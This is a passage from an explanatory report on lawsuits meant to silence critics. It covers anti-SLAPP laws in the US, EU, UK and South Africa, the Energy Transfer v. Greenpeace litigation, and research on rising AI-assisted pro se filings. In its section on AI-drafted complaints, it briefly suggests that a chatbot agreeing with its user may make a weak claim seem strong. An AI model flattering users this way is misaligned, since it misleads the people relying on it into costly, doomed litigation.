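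On average, then, the short sellers were right that the shares were overpriced, but some of their accusations may still have been false. An honest company can be overpriced, and some investors may have sold because they saw a public fight with short sellers as a sign of trouble. Wirecard's critics were right about the fraud itself, which vindicates them more strongly than a falling share price would.

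Lamont attributes the low returns to the companies' actions, which he says made short selling harder and so let the shares stay overpriced for a time. If he is right, the tactics did hold back some trading. But the returns don't measure how many critics fell silent, because a short seller may keep criticising a company after closing his position, or stop while still holding it. The returns also average lawsuits together with tactics that involved no state institution.

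Some short sellers probably mislead the market. Ogorodniks and Sirbu (2020) examined 940 public campaigns against US companies between 2010 and 2017. In 12% of them, the share price fell sharply and then recovered, as it would if someone had spread misleading information for a quick profit. An honest mistake could produce the same pattern. Ogorodniks and Sirbu found that short sellers were, on average, informed investors betting against temporarily overpriced shares.

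Short sellers can also limit hostility from companies by keeping their positions private, since US law does not require them to disclose those positions (*Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*, 2026). A fund that stays silent may still profit from what it knows, but other investors never hear its reasons. Studies of public battles, such as Lamont's, cannot include these funds.

### What court records leave out

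Every collection of lawsuits leaves out the critics who gave in to a letter threatening a lawsuit, because they never appear in a court file. To see how much this could matter, suppose that court records show 200 suits against critics. In 50 of them, the critic withdrew her statement and the case ended. The other 150 went to judgment, and the critics won 120 of those, or 80%.

| Critics who gave in to a letter before any suit | Total critics threatened | Share who gave in |
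|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 32% |
| 800 | 1,000 | 85% |

The court records are identical in both rows, so a researcher with only those records could not tell whether the threats had silenced a third of the critics or nearly all of them. Neither figure includes people who never spoke in the first place.

Famous cases are even less typical. The cases of Eliot Higgins and the Center for Countering Digital Hate are well known partly because both fought back, and the cases produced rulings and news reports. Canan and Pring measured a similar bias in their material. The cases they found through legal research had lasted almost two years longer than the rest, probably because judges usually publish opinions only after a case has gone on for some time.

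People who rely on published cases will therefore tend to overestimate how often targets resist. Those who rely on campaign groups may underestimate it, since targets who feel badly hurt have more reason to ask for help.

### Comparing places with and without anti-SLAPP laws

Researchers can partly get around this problem by looking for the effects of silence instead of the people who were silenced. US states adopted laws against SLAPPs in different years. If companies were using lawsuits to suppress criticism, those effects should change after a state makes such suits harder to bring.

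The usual method is called difference-in-differences. If factory emissions fell by 10% in states that adopted a law and by 7% over the same years in states without one, researchers using this method would attribute the extra three percentage points to the law. This assumes that both groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend.

*Silencing Pollution* (Chen, Ke and Kuang, 2026) applied a version of this method to laws passed between 1990 and 2019. It compared companies around the time of each new law, so that states that had already changed their rules were not treated as unaffected. Toxic emissions fell significantly after the laws without a drop in economic activity, which counts against the explanation that factories produced less. Green innovation and spending on reducing pollution also increased.

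Guernsey, Serfling and Yan (2026), in *When Speaking Freely Pays*, found that the laws lowered the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares. They used data from places without a law to estimate what would have happened elsewhere if no law had passed. They also found an increase in unfavourable information from outsiders after states adopted the laws. Such information is closer to a direct measure of speech than emissions are, and the increase suggests that some critics had been holding back.

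The main risk in crediting anti-SLAPP laws with these changes is that something else changed at the same time. Politicians who favour an anti-SLAPP law may also pass stricter environmental rules, and a local newspaper may become more critical for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. A company may also have factories, critics and lawsuits in several states, which makes it hard to tell which law protects whom. Even if the laws caused the changes, a fall in emissions doesn't show how many people began to speak out.

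Schaufele (2022) concludes in *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws* that the economic effects of SLAPPs are narrower than people often claim. He adapts the standard economic model of frivolous lawsuits to a claimant who sues over a private harm, usually to his reputation, while also protecting a separate project such as a property development. An anti-SLAPP law could also discourage people with genuine claims from suing, and they would be as hard to count as silenced critics.

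Seven states adopted versions of a model anti-SLAPP law between January 2025 and March 2026, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Latest developments*. More evidence should become available from these states, where researchers could record local criticism now and compare it with later years.

### Which claims hold up

There is good evidence that some people fall silent even though they would probably win in court, because targets have said so in interviews and a few cases are enough to prove it. Companies' power to sue had probably also been keeping some unfavourable information from the public. The main evidence for this is the comparisons between states, which don't depend on finding people who gave in.

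No study supports a general figure for how often these methods silence critics. Canan and Pring's data do not show either that SLAPPs usually silence their targets or that they rarely do. Targets win four-fifths of these suits, but that figure leaves out everyone who gave in before a suit began.

Almost all of this research concerns lawsuits and legal threats. Little evidence beyond individual stories shows how often false reports to regulators or swatting calls silence critics.

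## Legal protection against abusive lawsuits

Lawmakers have written more rules against abusive lawsuits than against malicious complaints to regulators. Most of these are meant to reduce the legal costs that make a weak suit effective. Some let a judge examine the claim before the target has spent much on her defence, others make a losing claimant pay the target's legal bill, and the stronger laws do both.

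### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

California adopted its anti-SLAPP statute in 1992. It lets a defendant ask the court, soon after a suit begins, to strike out claims over public speech.

In September 2023 the journalist Jack Poulson published a police report about Maury Blackman, then chief executive of the data company Premise. Police had arrested Blackman for felony domestic violence, and a court had sealed the report, which California allows when an arrest does not lead to a conviction. Poulson had received it from a confidential source, Nayar explains. Blackman resigned that December. In October 2024 he sued Poulson, Poulson's nonprofit, the newsletter platform Substack and Amazon Web Services for $25 million. He said the story had cost him his job, and he relied heavily on a state law against publishing sealed arrest reports, according to Gazetteer SF's *A former tech CEO is on a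 crusade*.

The defendants responded with an anti-SLAPP motion, which required them to show that Blackman was suing over speech on a public issue, but not that he meant to silence anyone. The motion is therefore much easier to use than the sham exception for petitions, which requires an improper purpose. The trial judge accepted that the report concerned a public issue. Poulson had already covered Blackman's company in a newsletter with at least 3,000 subscribers, according to Libertarian Guide's *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over Journalist's Publication of Information About Sealed Arrest*.

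Blackman then had to show a "probability" of winning, which in California courts means only a legally sound claim and enough evidence for a jury to find in his favour if it believes his witnesses. The judge does not decide who is telling the truth. Blackman's suit failed because the court found that the First Amendment protected Poulson's reporting, according to a lawyer for Poulson quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Judge tosses SF lawsuit that spurred Streisand effect for tech execs arrest*.

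Discovery normally stops while the motion is pending, and a defendant who wins the motion can recover legal fees. Blackman appealed, and in September 2026 the California Court of Appeal upheld the decision to strike his suit. Noble (2026), in *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO's Meritless Lawsuit*, calls the case an attempt by a powerful man to silence negative reporting. Her organisation, EFF, represented Poulson.

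Blackman had a grievance, since a court had sealed his arrest report and he lost a senior job a few months after it appeared online. But a law that punished journalists for publishing a true document they had obtained lawfully would also protect officials and executives with much more to hide.

The motion was of little use to Poulson before the lawsuit began. In autumn 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney's Office sent three letters demanding that he and Substack remove the reporting, according to the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group. A brief in Blackman's appeal, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), says Blackman and the city attorney threatened civil penalties under the law on sealed arrests. Poulson told Gazetteer SF that the conflict had caused him considerable distress long before Blackman sued. The coalition says that when the sealed-arrest law was challenged in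 court, the officials responsible declined to defend it.

### California's statute and the model law

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for US states to adopt, published its own version, the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act (UPEPA), in 2020. The table compares it with California's statute. States often change details when they adopt the model.

| | California | UPEPA |
|---|---|---|
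| **Speech it covers** | Statements in or about official proceedings, and other speech on public issues | Much the same |
| **Time to file the motion** | 60 days after the defendant receives the complaint, or later with permission | 60 days, or later for good cause |
| **What the claimant must show** | A legally sound claim with some evidence behind it | Some evidence for every essential element, and a claim that raises a real legal or factual dispute |
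| **What stops** | Discovery | Generally all other proceedings between the two sides |
| **Exceptions to the pause** | Specific discovery for good cause | Limited discovery if a party needs particular information to argue the motion |
| **Early appeal** | Either side may appeal | A defendant who loses the motion may appeal at once |
| **Legal fees** | The claimant pays if the motion succeeds; the defendant pays if it was frivolous or meant only to delay | The same |
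| **Main commercial exemption** | Many statements by businesses about their own or a competitor's products | Many claims against sellers over statements about what they sell |

An early appeal lets a higher court correct a wrongly refused motion before the defendant has paid for discovery and a trial. But it can delay an honest claimant's case for years, as happened to the California parents in *DC v RR* who sued over threats to their son.

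Neither law includes a test for whether a claimant is abusive. In the version of the invented quarry case where Anna Lind wrongly accuses the company of poisoning a stream with arsenic, her motion would probably fail, because the company could show that the spill was diesel and that it had lost two customers. The director's email about keeping her away from the planning hearing would make no difference, since a judge deciding the motion would assess the claim rather than the company's motive for bringing it.

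### What the rules do to the target's costs

In the other version of the case, Lind has only repeated an official inspection report accurately. She retreats because standing firm has an expected cost of €102,500, more than the €40,000 that being free to criticise the quarry is worth to her. The table recalculates that expected cost under different rules, assuming her chance of losing stays at 5%.

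| Rule | Money she has to find for her defence | Expected cost of standing firm | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | €100,000 | €102,500 | Retreats |
| She recovers 90% of her costs if she wins | €100,000 | €17,000 | Stands firm |
| Early dismissal cuts the defence to €20,000, with no recovery | €20,000 | €22,500 | Stands firm |
| Early dismissal and 90% recovery | €20,000 | €5,400 | Stands firm |

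Recovering costs lowers the expected cost slightly more than early dismissal alone, but a retired nurse may be unable to raise €100,000 while she waits to be repaid. Early dismissal probably helps her more than the table shows, because she could borrow €20,000 against her house without risking its full value.

The early-dismissal figures assume that the motion succeeds whenever Lind would eventually win. If it fails, she must also pay for the rest of the defence. Suppose this costs another €80,000 and she recovers nothing. She would then stand firm only if the motion had more than about a 78% chance of success. If she also recovered 90% of the motion's cost when it succeeded, the threshold would fall to about 64%. A law that judges apply unpredictably may therefore do little to protect a cautious critic, even one with a good case.

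The rules affect the company less than they affect Lind. Without fee shifting, its suit is worth filing if there is more than about a 3% chance that she retreats. If the company has to pay €18,000 towards her costs whenever she resists, that chance still only has to be above about 9%, not counting its own lawyers' work on the motion. A rich claimant may still think the suit is worth the risk. The law helps mainly by making Lind more likely to resist, which it can do only if she has heard of it.

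### New state laws and the federal courts

Nine states have enacted or strengthened anti-SLAPP laws since the beginning of 2025, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Delaware, Idaho, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Montana, Ohio and South Dakota adopted versions of UPEPA. Missouri's took effect on 28 August 2026, replacing a law that covered only speech at public hearings and government meetings.

In 2012 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that defendants could use the state's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation) only if they showed that the suit was frivolous and filed in retaliation. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 made the claimant's motive irrelevant. Illinois dropped the narrow definition after more than a decade, which suggests that proving motive was too hard for the law to be much use.

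Ohio courts have already used the new procedure in small disputes. In *Kertesz v. Pidikiti*, a judge dismissed a defamation claim against someone who had called the claimant a racist, because the word was a constitutionally protected opinion and not a provably false statement of fact. The speech came before the law took effect, but the judge applied the law because the lawsuit was filed afterwards.

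Federal courts do not always apply these rules. They have their own procedures for dismissing weak cases and use them even when state law governs the claim. A federal judge considering an early motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint, while UPEPA lets both sides submit sworn statements and documents. Appeals courts based in New York, Atlanta and New Orleans have refused to apply state anti-SLAPP procedures because of conflicts like this one. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applies much of that state's anti-SLAPP law, but in 2025 it stopped allowing defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion to appeal immediately.

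In *Berk v. Choy* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not apply a Delaware law requiring patients who sue for malpractice to file an expert's statement at the start, because the federal rules already govern what a complaint must contain. A claimant can make a similar argument against an anti-SLAPP law that requires early evidence. This matters to the Center for Countering Digital Hate because the federal judge who dismissed X's suit against it relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law.

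If anti-SLAPP protection depends on the court, claimants have a reason to choose where they sue. Someone with a weak claim can look for a connection to a state without an anti-SLAPP law, or sue in a federal court that won't apply one.

### The EU directive

The EU adopted its Anti-SLAPP Directive, Directive 2024/1069, in April 2024. It sets minimum rules that each member state has to put into national law, and national rules can be stronger. The target of a civil suit over public participation can ask for several kinds of protection:

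- **Early dismissal:** the court can throw out a manifestly unfounded claim at the earliest possible stage, and the claimant has to show why it deserves to continue.
- **Security for costs:** under Article 10, the court can require the claimant to set aside money for the target's legal costs while the case is going on.
- **Costs and penalties:** a claimant who brought an abusive case can have to pay the target's full legal costs, unless they are excessive, and face a penalty or another equally effective measure.
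- **Foreign judgments:** courts in the EU must refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU if the case behind it would count as manifestly unfounded or abusive under their own law. A target based in the EU can also sue at home for the damage and costs that such a case caused.

Security for costs deals with a weakness in ordinary fee shifting, which is that a defendant who wins may be unable to collect. Eliot Higgins had little hope of collecting from Yevgeny Prigozhin after the court struck out Prigozhin's claim. If a court had made Prigozhin deposit £70,000 at the start, Higgins would have had something to collect, provided the sanctions authorities allowed the payment. Leaving €100,000 in a court account for two years would only modestly inconvenience the quarry company, so deterring it would depend more on the penalty.

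The directive applies only to cross-border cases. It excludes a suit if both parties, the court and all other relevant parts of the dispute are in the same member state. The European Commission had wanted to include domestic disputes over matters that concerned more than one country, but member states removed that part. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, only 8.5% of the 1,303 cases that the coalition CASE documented for 2010–2024 meet the cross-border condition. The rest are unprotected unless national law goes further. The directive also does not cover criminal cases.

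Future courts may accept a different share than 8.5%. The German contact point for people facing such suits found a cross-border element in 11 of about 40 cases, or more than a quarter. The contact point may attract more international disputes, or it may read the condition more broadly. Lind would probably get nothing from the directive if she, the company, the court and the stream were all in one country. That could change if a foreign parent company brought the suit.

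### Late national laws

Member states other than Denmark, which has an opt-out, had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. Van Houtert and Pasqua's *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* lists final laws in only seven of these 26 countries: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Finland's law was waiting for the president's approval, and Hungary did not appear to have started.

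On 15 July the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 countries that had not reported a complete set of measures. According to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, the countries were Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Spain. They had two months to answer. The Commission can send a formal opinion to any country whose answer is unsatisfactory, as ECO's *Bruxelas insta Portugal a proteger jornalistas de ações judiciais abusivas na UE* (2026) explains, and can eventually take it to the EU's Court of Justice.

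The reasons for the delay differ. Bulgaria had a finished draft, and the public consultation on it ended on 18 May, but the government had not sent it to parliament in July, according to *България трябва спешно да приеме анти-SLAPP законодателство*, from the Bulgarian news site Под Тепето. The Dutch bill would make a single amendment to the civil procedure code, on security for costs. Dutch ministers may think existing law covers the rest of the directive, but a judge who has never used a general rule to dismiss a case early might not start doing so because of the directive.

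In Germany, lawmakers heard from judges, practitioners and campaign groups about whether a bill against abusive lawsuits should cover purely domestic cases. The bill was still before the Bundestag in August. Greenpeace's *Anti-SLAPP-Richtlinie* (2025) criticises it for offering only limited protection.

### Britain and South Africa

Under the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, courts in England and Wales must strike out a suit that counts as a SLAPP unless the claimant shows that the claim is more likely than not to succeed at trial. This test is much harder to meet than California's, which requires only minimal evidence. The Act also limits the claimant's ability to recover costs from the defendant. It left the detailed procedure to new court rules, which the authorities still had not made more than a year later.

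The protection covers only speech about economic crime, such as fraud, bribery or money laundering. Lind might qualify if she wrote that the quarry company had bribed the planning inspector, but she would not if she wrote that it had polluted the stream. The protection is this narrow because Parliament was passing an economic crime bill at the time and the speech rules had to fit into it. There is little reason to think that critics of corruption need protection more than critics of pollution do. A broader private member's bill failed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

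In 2022, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the existing doctrine of abuse of process could be used as a defence against a SLAPP. The mining company Mineral Sands Resources and others had sued three environmental lawyers and three activists for criticising its mining projects, demanding 14.25 million rand or an apology. The defendants had relied only on the company's motive, which the court found insufficient. A defendant must also show that the claimant is misusing the legal process to silence her rather than to vindicate a right, and that the suit seriously threatens freedom of expression. The merit of the claim also counts. The court let the defendants revise their defence.

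This test fits the ordinary meaning of abuse better than California's does, and it is less likely to stop an honest claimant. Its weakness is the cost of proving an improper purpose. The director's email would help Lind greatly, but she might have to pay for discovery to find it. In a related ruling, the court held that companies generally cannot claim general damages for harm to their reputation when the speech was part of a public debate on a matter of legitimate public interest. That reduces the sum a company can threaten to claim from a critic, and the critic does not have to prove why the company sued.

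### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

The pipeline company Energy Transfer won a jury verdict of about $667 million against three Greenpeace organisations in March 2025. The case arose from protests in 2016 and 2017 against the company's Dakota Access oil pipeline. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream of the pipeline's Missouri River crossing, led the protests because it feared for its water supply. Thousands of people joined the protest camps, and police made hundreds of arrests.

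Energy Transfer first sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017. After a judge dismissed that case, the company sued in the state courts of North Dakota, which has no anti-SLAPP law, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Court orders Greenpeace to pay US$345mil to US oil pipeline company* (2026). It accused Greenpeace of defamation, trespass, conspiracy and other wrongs.

The company's lawyer, Trey Cox, argued that Greenpeace had exploited a small local dispute for its own agenda. He said it had paid professional protesters, trained others, shared intelligence on the pipeline's route and sent lockboxes that people could use to chain themselves to equipment. According to Associated Press' *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026), Greenpeace said there was no evidence for these claims and that it had little or no involvement. The jury heard dozens of witnesses over more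 than three weeks and sided with the company.

Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million because some damages had been counted twice. Energy Transfer objected. On 2 November 2026 Gion refused to order a new trial. Greenpeace had argued that the jury pool in Morton County was biased because many residents had bad memories of the protests and the local economy depends on energy. It also pointed to mailers criticising the protests that were sent around the area before the trial. Gion answered that every juror had sworn to be impartial and that another long trial elsewhere could delay other cases for years, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). He left the claims of legal error to a higher court. Greenpeace (2026) says it will appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

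The verdict makes it hard to call the suit baseless. Bringing lockboxes to a construction site, if Greenpeace did that, is different from writing a critical report. But a suit can have some merit and still mainly burden public speech. Energy Transfer's chief executive, Kelcy Warren, said in a 2017 interview that money was not his main aim and that he wanted to send a message that such unlawful conduct would not be tolerated. His statement, like Peter Thiel's explanation for funding the case against Gawker, could describe either legitimate deterrence or an attempt to frighten critics.

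An anti-SLAPP law might not have protected Greenpeace from Energy Transfer's lawsuit. Greenpeace could have filed a motion to test the defamation claims early, but the claims about physical obstruction would have been harder to present as claims about speech. To defeat the motion, Energy Transfer would have needed only enough evidence to go to a jury, and a jury later found its evidence convincing. The greatest danger to Greenpeace now is the $345 million in damages, which is far more than the assets Greenpeace USA has reported and which rules about defence costs do not reduce.

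### The countersuit in Amsterdam

Two weeks before the trial, Greenpeace International sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam, where it is based. It asked the court to declare the American litigation a SLAPP and award it damages and costs. It was the first party to invoke the directive, according to National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026).

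Energy Transfer asked the North Dakota courts to stop the Dutch case, arguing that it was an attempt to cancel the jury's verdict. Gion refused, but on 7 May 2026 the state's Supreme Court overruled him by four votes to one and told him to issue a narrow order. The order would bar Greenpeace International from arguing abroad that the North Dakota case lacked a foundation, but would still let it sue over matters that case had not decided, such as the dismissed federal suit and statements the company had made outside court. Greenpeace called the narrow wording a positive outcome because it could continue with the rest of the Dutch case.

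On 3 June the Amsterdam court rejected Energy Transfer's request to throw out the countersuit, a decision that Associated Press' *Dutch court agrees to hear Greenpeace lawsuit against US energy company* (2026) called a preliminary victory. But the court held that the directive did not apply, because Energy Transfer had started its American cases in 2017 and 2019, before the directive came into force in May 2024. The judges based their jurisdiction on ordinary Dutch rules about where harm occurs. A financial loss in the Netherlands would not have been enough by itself, but Greenpeace had coordinated its defence from Amsterdam and said the litigation had diverted resources from its work there (Mondaq's *Amsterdam District Court Renders Interim Judgment In International Anti-SLAPP Dispute*).

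The Dutch court also refused to wait for the American appeal. In its view, the North Dakota case concerned Greenpeace's conduct during the protests, while the Dutch case concerned Energy Transfer's conduct in suing. It set 15 July as the date for the company's defence, according to TAG24's *Greenpeace counter-suit over massive US pipeline protest fine green lit*.

In August Gion followed the state Supreme Court's instructions and ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim that the North Dakota suit lacked a legal foundation. He also barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the verdict. His order applies to Greenpeace and cannot bind the Dutch judges. Greenpeace says it may still argue that Energy Transfer acted abusively in the case, even though the company won. That is possible in principle, but Justice Jerod Tufte, who wrote the North Dakota opinion, doubted that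 Greenpeace could argue this on the complaint it had filed without contradicting the jury.

Each side has reason to complain about the other's choice of court. Energy Transfer sued again in North Dakota's state courts after losing in federal court there, and Greenpeace asked a Dutch court to condemn a case that an American jury was about to hear. Foreign verdicts would mean little if every losing defendant could bring a new case at home, but if none could, the protection against abusive foreign cases would be worthless to organisations sued abroad.

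### Honest claimants and powerful defendants

A claimant may need discovery to prove a valid claim, but an anti-SLAPP motion usually requires him to present his evidence first. Public figures in the United States can win a defamation case only if the critic knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Suppose Lind wrote that the quarry had spilled arsenic when she knew it was diesel, and had admitted this in a message to a friend. If the company counted as a public figure, it would badly need that message, but her motion would stop it from asking for her phone records.

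California and the model law both let a judge allow limited discovery in such a case. This only partly helps, because the company has to explain what it needs and may not know that the message exists. The low standard of proof helps more. A claimant does not have to persuade the judge that his evidence is true, and courts have struck down laws that required more. Washington's Supreme Court did so in 2015 and Minnesota's in 2017, because those states' laws made judges decide factual disputes that belonged to a jury. Both states later adopted UPEPA.

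A pending case in Ohio could test how this procedure works when the facts depend on one person's word against another's. Max Miller, a congressman, is suing his ex-wife, Emily Moreno, for defamation over a Daily Mail article reporting her allegation that he threw scalding water on her during their marriage. Her lawyers argue that possible violence by an elected official is plainly a matter of public concern. If Miller swears that it never happened, the judge may have to let the claim continue, because a jury must decide whom to believe. The procedure allows a judge to dismiss claims that would fail even if the claimant's account were true.

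Powerful defendants use these laws too. In *Tesaro v. AnaptysBio*, a dispute between two drug companies over a licence, Tesaro accused AnaptysBio of signalling that it would break their contract. AnaptysBio tried to have the claim dismissed under Delaware's new law, arguing that its pre-lawsuit communications were protected speech. The court refused because a defendant must show a connection between the protected speech and the claim, and it held that these communications were only evidence of the alleged breach, not the reason AnaptysBio might be liable.

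That reasoning should keep most contract disputes out of the procedure. Otherwise, almost any company could claim that its business letters were protected speech. But the court also ruled that AnaptysBio did not have to pay Tesaro's legal fees for opposing the motion, because the motion was neither frivolous nor meant only to delay. A company with a plausible argument can therefore pause a case at little risk beyond its own legal fees. Making every defendant who loses such a motion pay the other side's fees would discourage this, but it would also deter critics like Lind from filing one.

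The Church of Scientology has used California's law against abusive lawsuits to seek dismissal of claims by women who accuse it of harassing them after they reported the actor Danny Masterson for sexual assault. In May 2026 an appeals court let most of their stalking and emotional-distress claims continue and struck out only two allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scientology's Bids to Dismiss Masterson Suit Fails on Appeal* (2026). The women had sued in 2019, and an earlier dispute over religious arbitration caused part of the delay. The law still allowed a wealthy organisation to put its accusers through another round of litigation.

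Fee shifting can also hurt a poor claimant. The self-employed haulier who sincerely but wrongly thinks that Lind has ruined his name could owe her €18,000 after a successful motion. A judge can reduce an excessive bill, but even a reasonable one could be hard for him to pay. The alternative, though, is to leave the whole bill with Lind, who had told the truth. A cap based on the claimant's means would help him, but the state or a legal-aid fund would have to cover the difference if Lind was not to lose out.

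All these rules apply only after someone files a lawsuit, and many critics give in before then. The possibility of early dismissal would make a threatening letter less frightening, but only to someone who knows about it. An anti-SLAPP motion also would not have helped the AI policy group Encode when a sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's subpoena, because OpenAI had not sued Encode and there was no claim to strike out.

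## How generative AI changes the cost of filing

In the invented quarry case, the threat letter and complaint cost the company €10,000, nearly all of it for lawyers' time. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft both in minutes. Suppose this cuts the cost to €1,000, and the company still plans to drop the case as soon as Anna Lind resists. The suit would then be worth filing if the chance that she retreats were above about 0.3%, instead of about 3%.

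Cheap drafting matters more to someone like the self-employed haulier, who may never have been able to afford a lawyer, than to the company, which could anyway.

| Part of the work | Effect of AI on the filer's cost | What the filer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafting** | Falls to almost nothing | Decide what happened and what to ask for |
| **Legal research** | Falls | Check that the laws and cases exist |
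| **Replies** | Fall | Read the other side's answer |
| **Translation** | Falls | Find someone who can check it |
| **Court fee** | None | Pay it or qualify for a waiver |
| **Identity** | Little | Give a name, where the institution asks for one |
| **Evidence** | Little, beyond sorting documents | Find genuine records and witnesses |
| **Appearing in person** | None | Attend and answer questions |

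Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs $405. In England the fee for a money claim runs from £35 to £10,000, depending on the sum. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* says this fee can be an effective filter. Most regulators and ombudsmen charge the public nothing, so before generative AI the main obstacle to filing a complaint with them was often the effort of writing it.

Chatbots sometimes cite cases that do not exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without lawyers are the most likely to rely on AI for drafting and the least likely to have the commercial databases needed to check its citations. The share of invented citations found in court that come from people without lawyers has risen every year.

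### More people suing without a lawyer

A person who goes to court without a lawyer is called a pro se litigant. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. The pro se share stayed at around 11% until 2023, then rose to 14.5% in the year to September 2024 and 16.8% in the following year. There were 41,490 pro se cases in that last year, compared with an annual average of 23,210 before 2023, and the number of cases with lawyers did not decline.

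Nearly all the growth came from people bringing suits rather than defending them. It was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the early work is writing down what happened. Patent and securities cases, which need specialist knowledge throughout, showed almost no change.

Cases also produced more paperwork. A docket entry records a step in a case, such as a motion, a response or an order. By spring 2025, the average pro se case had 23.3 entries in its first six months, up 38% from 16.9. Because there were also more cases, the total number of entries per court rose by 158%. Entries in cases with lawyers rose by 23%, which suggests that lawyers were using AI too. Courts still finished about the same share of pro se cases within six months as before the pandemic.

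To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample mixes lawyers' complaints with pro se complaints, and probably contains too few pro se ones.

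Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to the tools at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without them.

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a Minnesota case in which Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. A federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later he sued again with help from ChatGPT and Claude, adding 50 further filings. Court staff had to read and catalogue each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling and said the court would shred anything else Sauve sent.

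### How AI-written complaints fare in court

A second 2026 paper, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in pro se cases and also examined who filed them and what happened to them. Cohen-Sasson searched 12,842 pro se complaints for three signs of AI drafting: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. After subtracting the share of complaints that already showed these signs before ChatGPT, Cohen-Sasson found that about 14% of those not written on a court form appeared to be AI-drafted.

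| Complaints written freely, after ChatGPT's release | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Filer had not appeared earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant formally answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

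The last three rows cover only finished cases, and there were too few judgments for the difference in wins to mean much. The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests three explanations, which can't be separated using these data: chatbots may supply citations without the specific facts that judges want, easy drafting may attract weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a poor claim seem strong.

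Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in the outcomes of pro se cases overall. The two findings are consistent, because if 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

Early dismissal spares defendants the most expensive stages, though they may already have paid a lawyer to ask for it.

Most of the flagged complaints came from new names, so serial litigants do not seem to explain them. The poorest litigants do not explain the wider surge either, because the share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

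### The Georgetown reply

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy blame AI and people without lawyers for more than their evidence supports. It calls AI detectors unreliable because they have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers and often miss paraphrased AI text. It also objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector Pangram did not include legal text.

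The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers that last point. If it missed paraphrased text, the true share would be higher than 18%. The small sample is a fairer objection. The 18% figure is based on 36 documents, so the true share could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 24%, though even the low end is far above 1%.

Georgetown's other explanations are rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. Debt seems unlikely to explain most of the growth, since people who can't pay usually become defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. But people in debt may also sue over a foreclosure or a credit report. The agencies' retreat began in 2025, too late to explain the rise to 14.5% in 2024, but it could explain part of the next increase.

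Georgetown's strongest point is that getting into court at all is valuable. Shah and Levy describe pro se cases mainly as a burden, but in their data settlements within six months rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Many of the people who settled presumably got something they would otherwise have gone without. In Vermont, pro se filings rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100, according to The Decoder, almost entirely because immigrants were asking a judge to make the government decide their long-delayed applications.

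These studies show that more people can now file lawsuits, but none measures how many do so to punish someone. Their categories put an immigrant with a stalled application in the same group as a man trying to ruin a critic. They also leave out companies that sue critics, because US federal courts require companies to appear through a lawyer.

### Ombudsmen and councils

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms for free. From a small sample, it estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments, according to Regulation Tomorrow. AI made some of those replies clearer, but others took staff a long time to check. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that some ran to more than 200 pages in answer to a six-page provisional decision.

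In its plans for 2027–28, the financial ombudsman said it expected 228,600 new complaints in the current year, 15% more than it had budgeted for. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the ombudsman named AI and the cost of living as causes but did not say how much each contributed.

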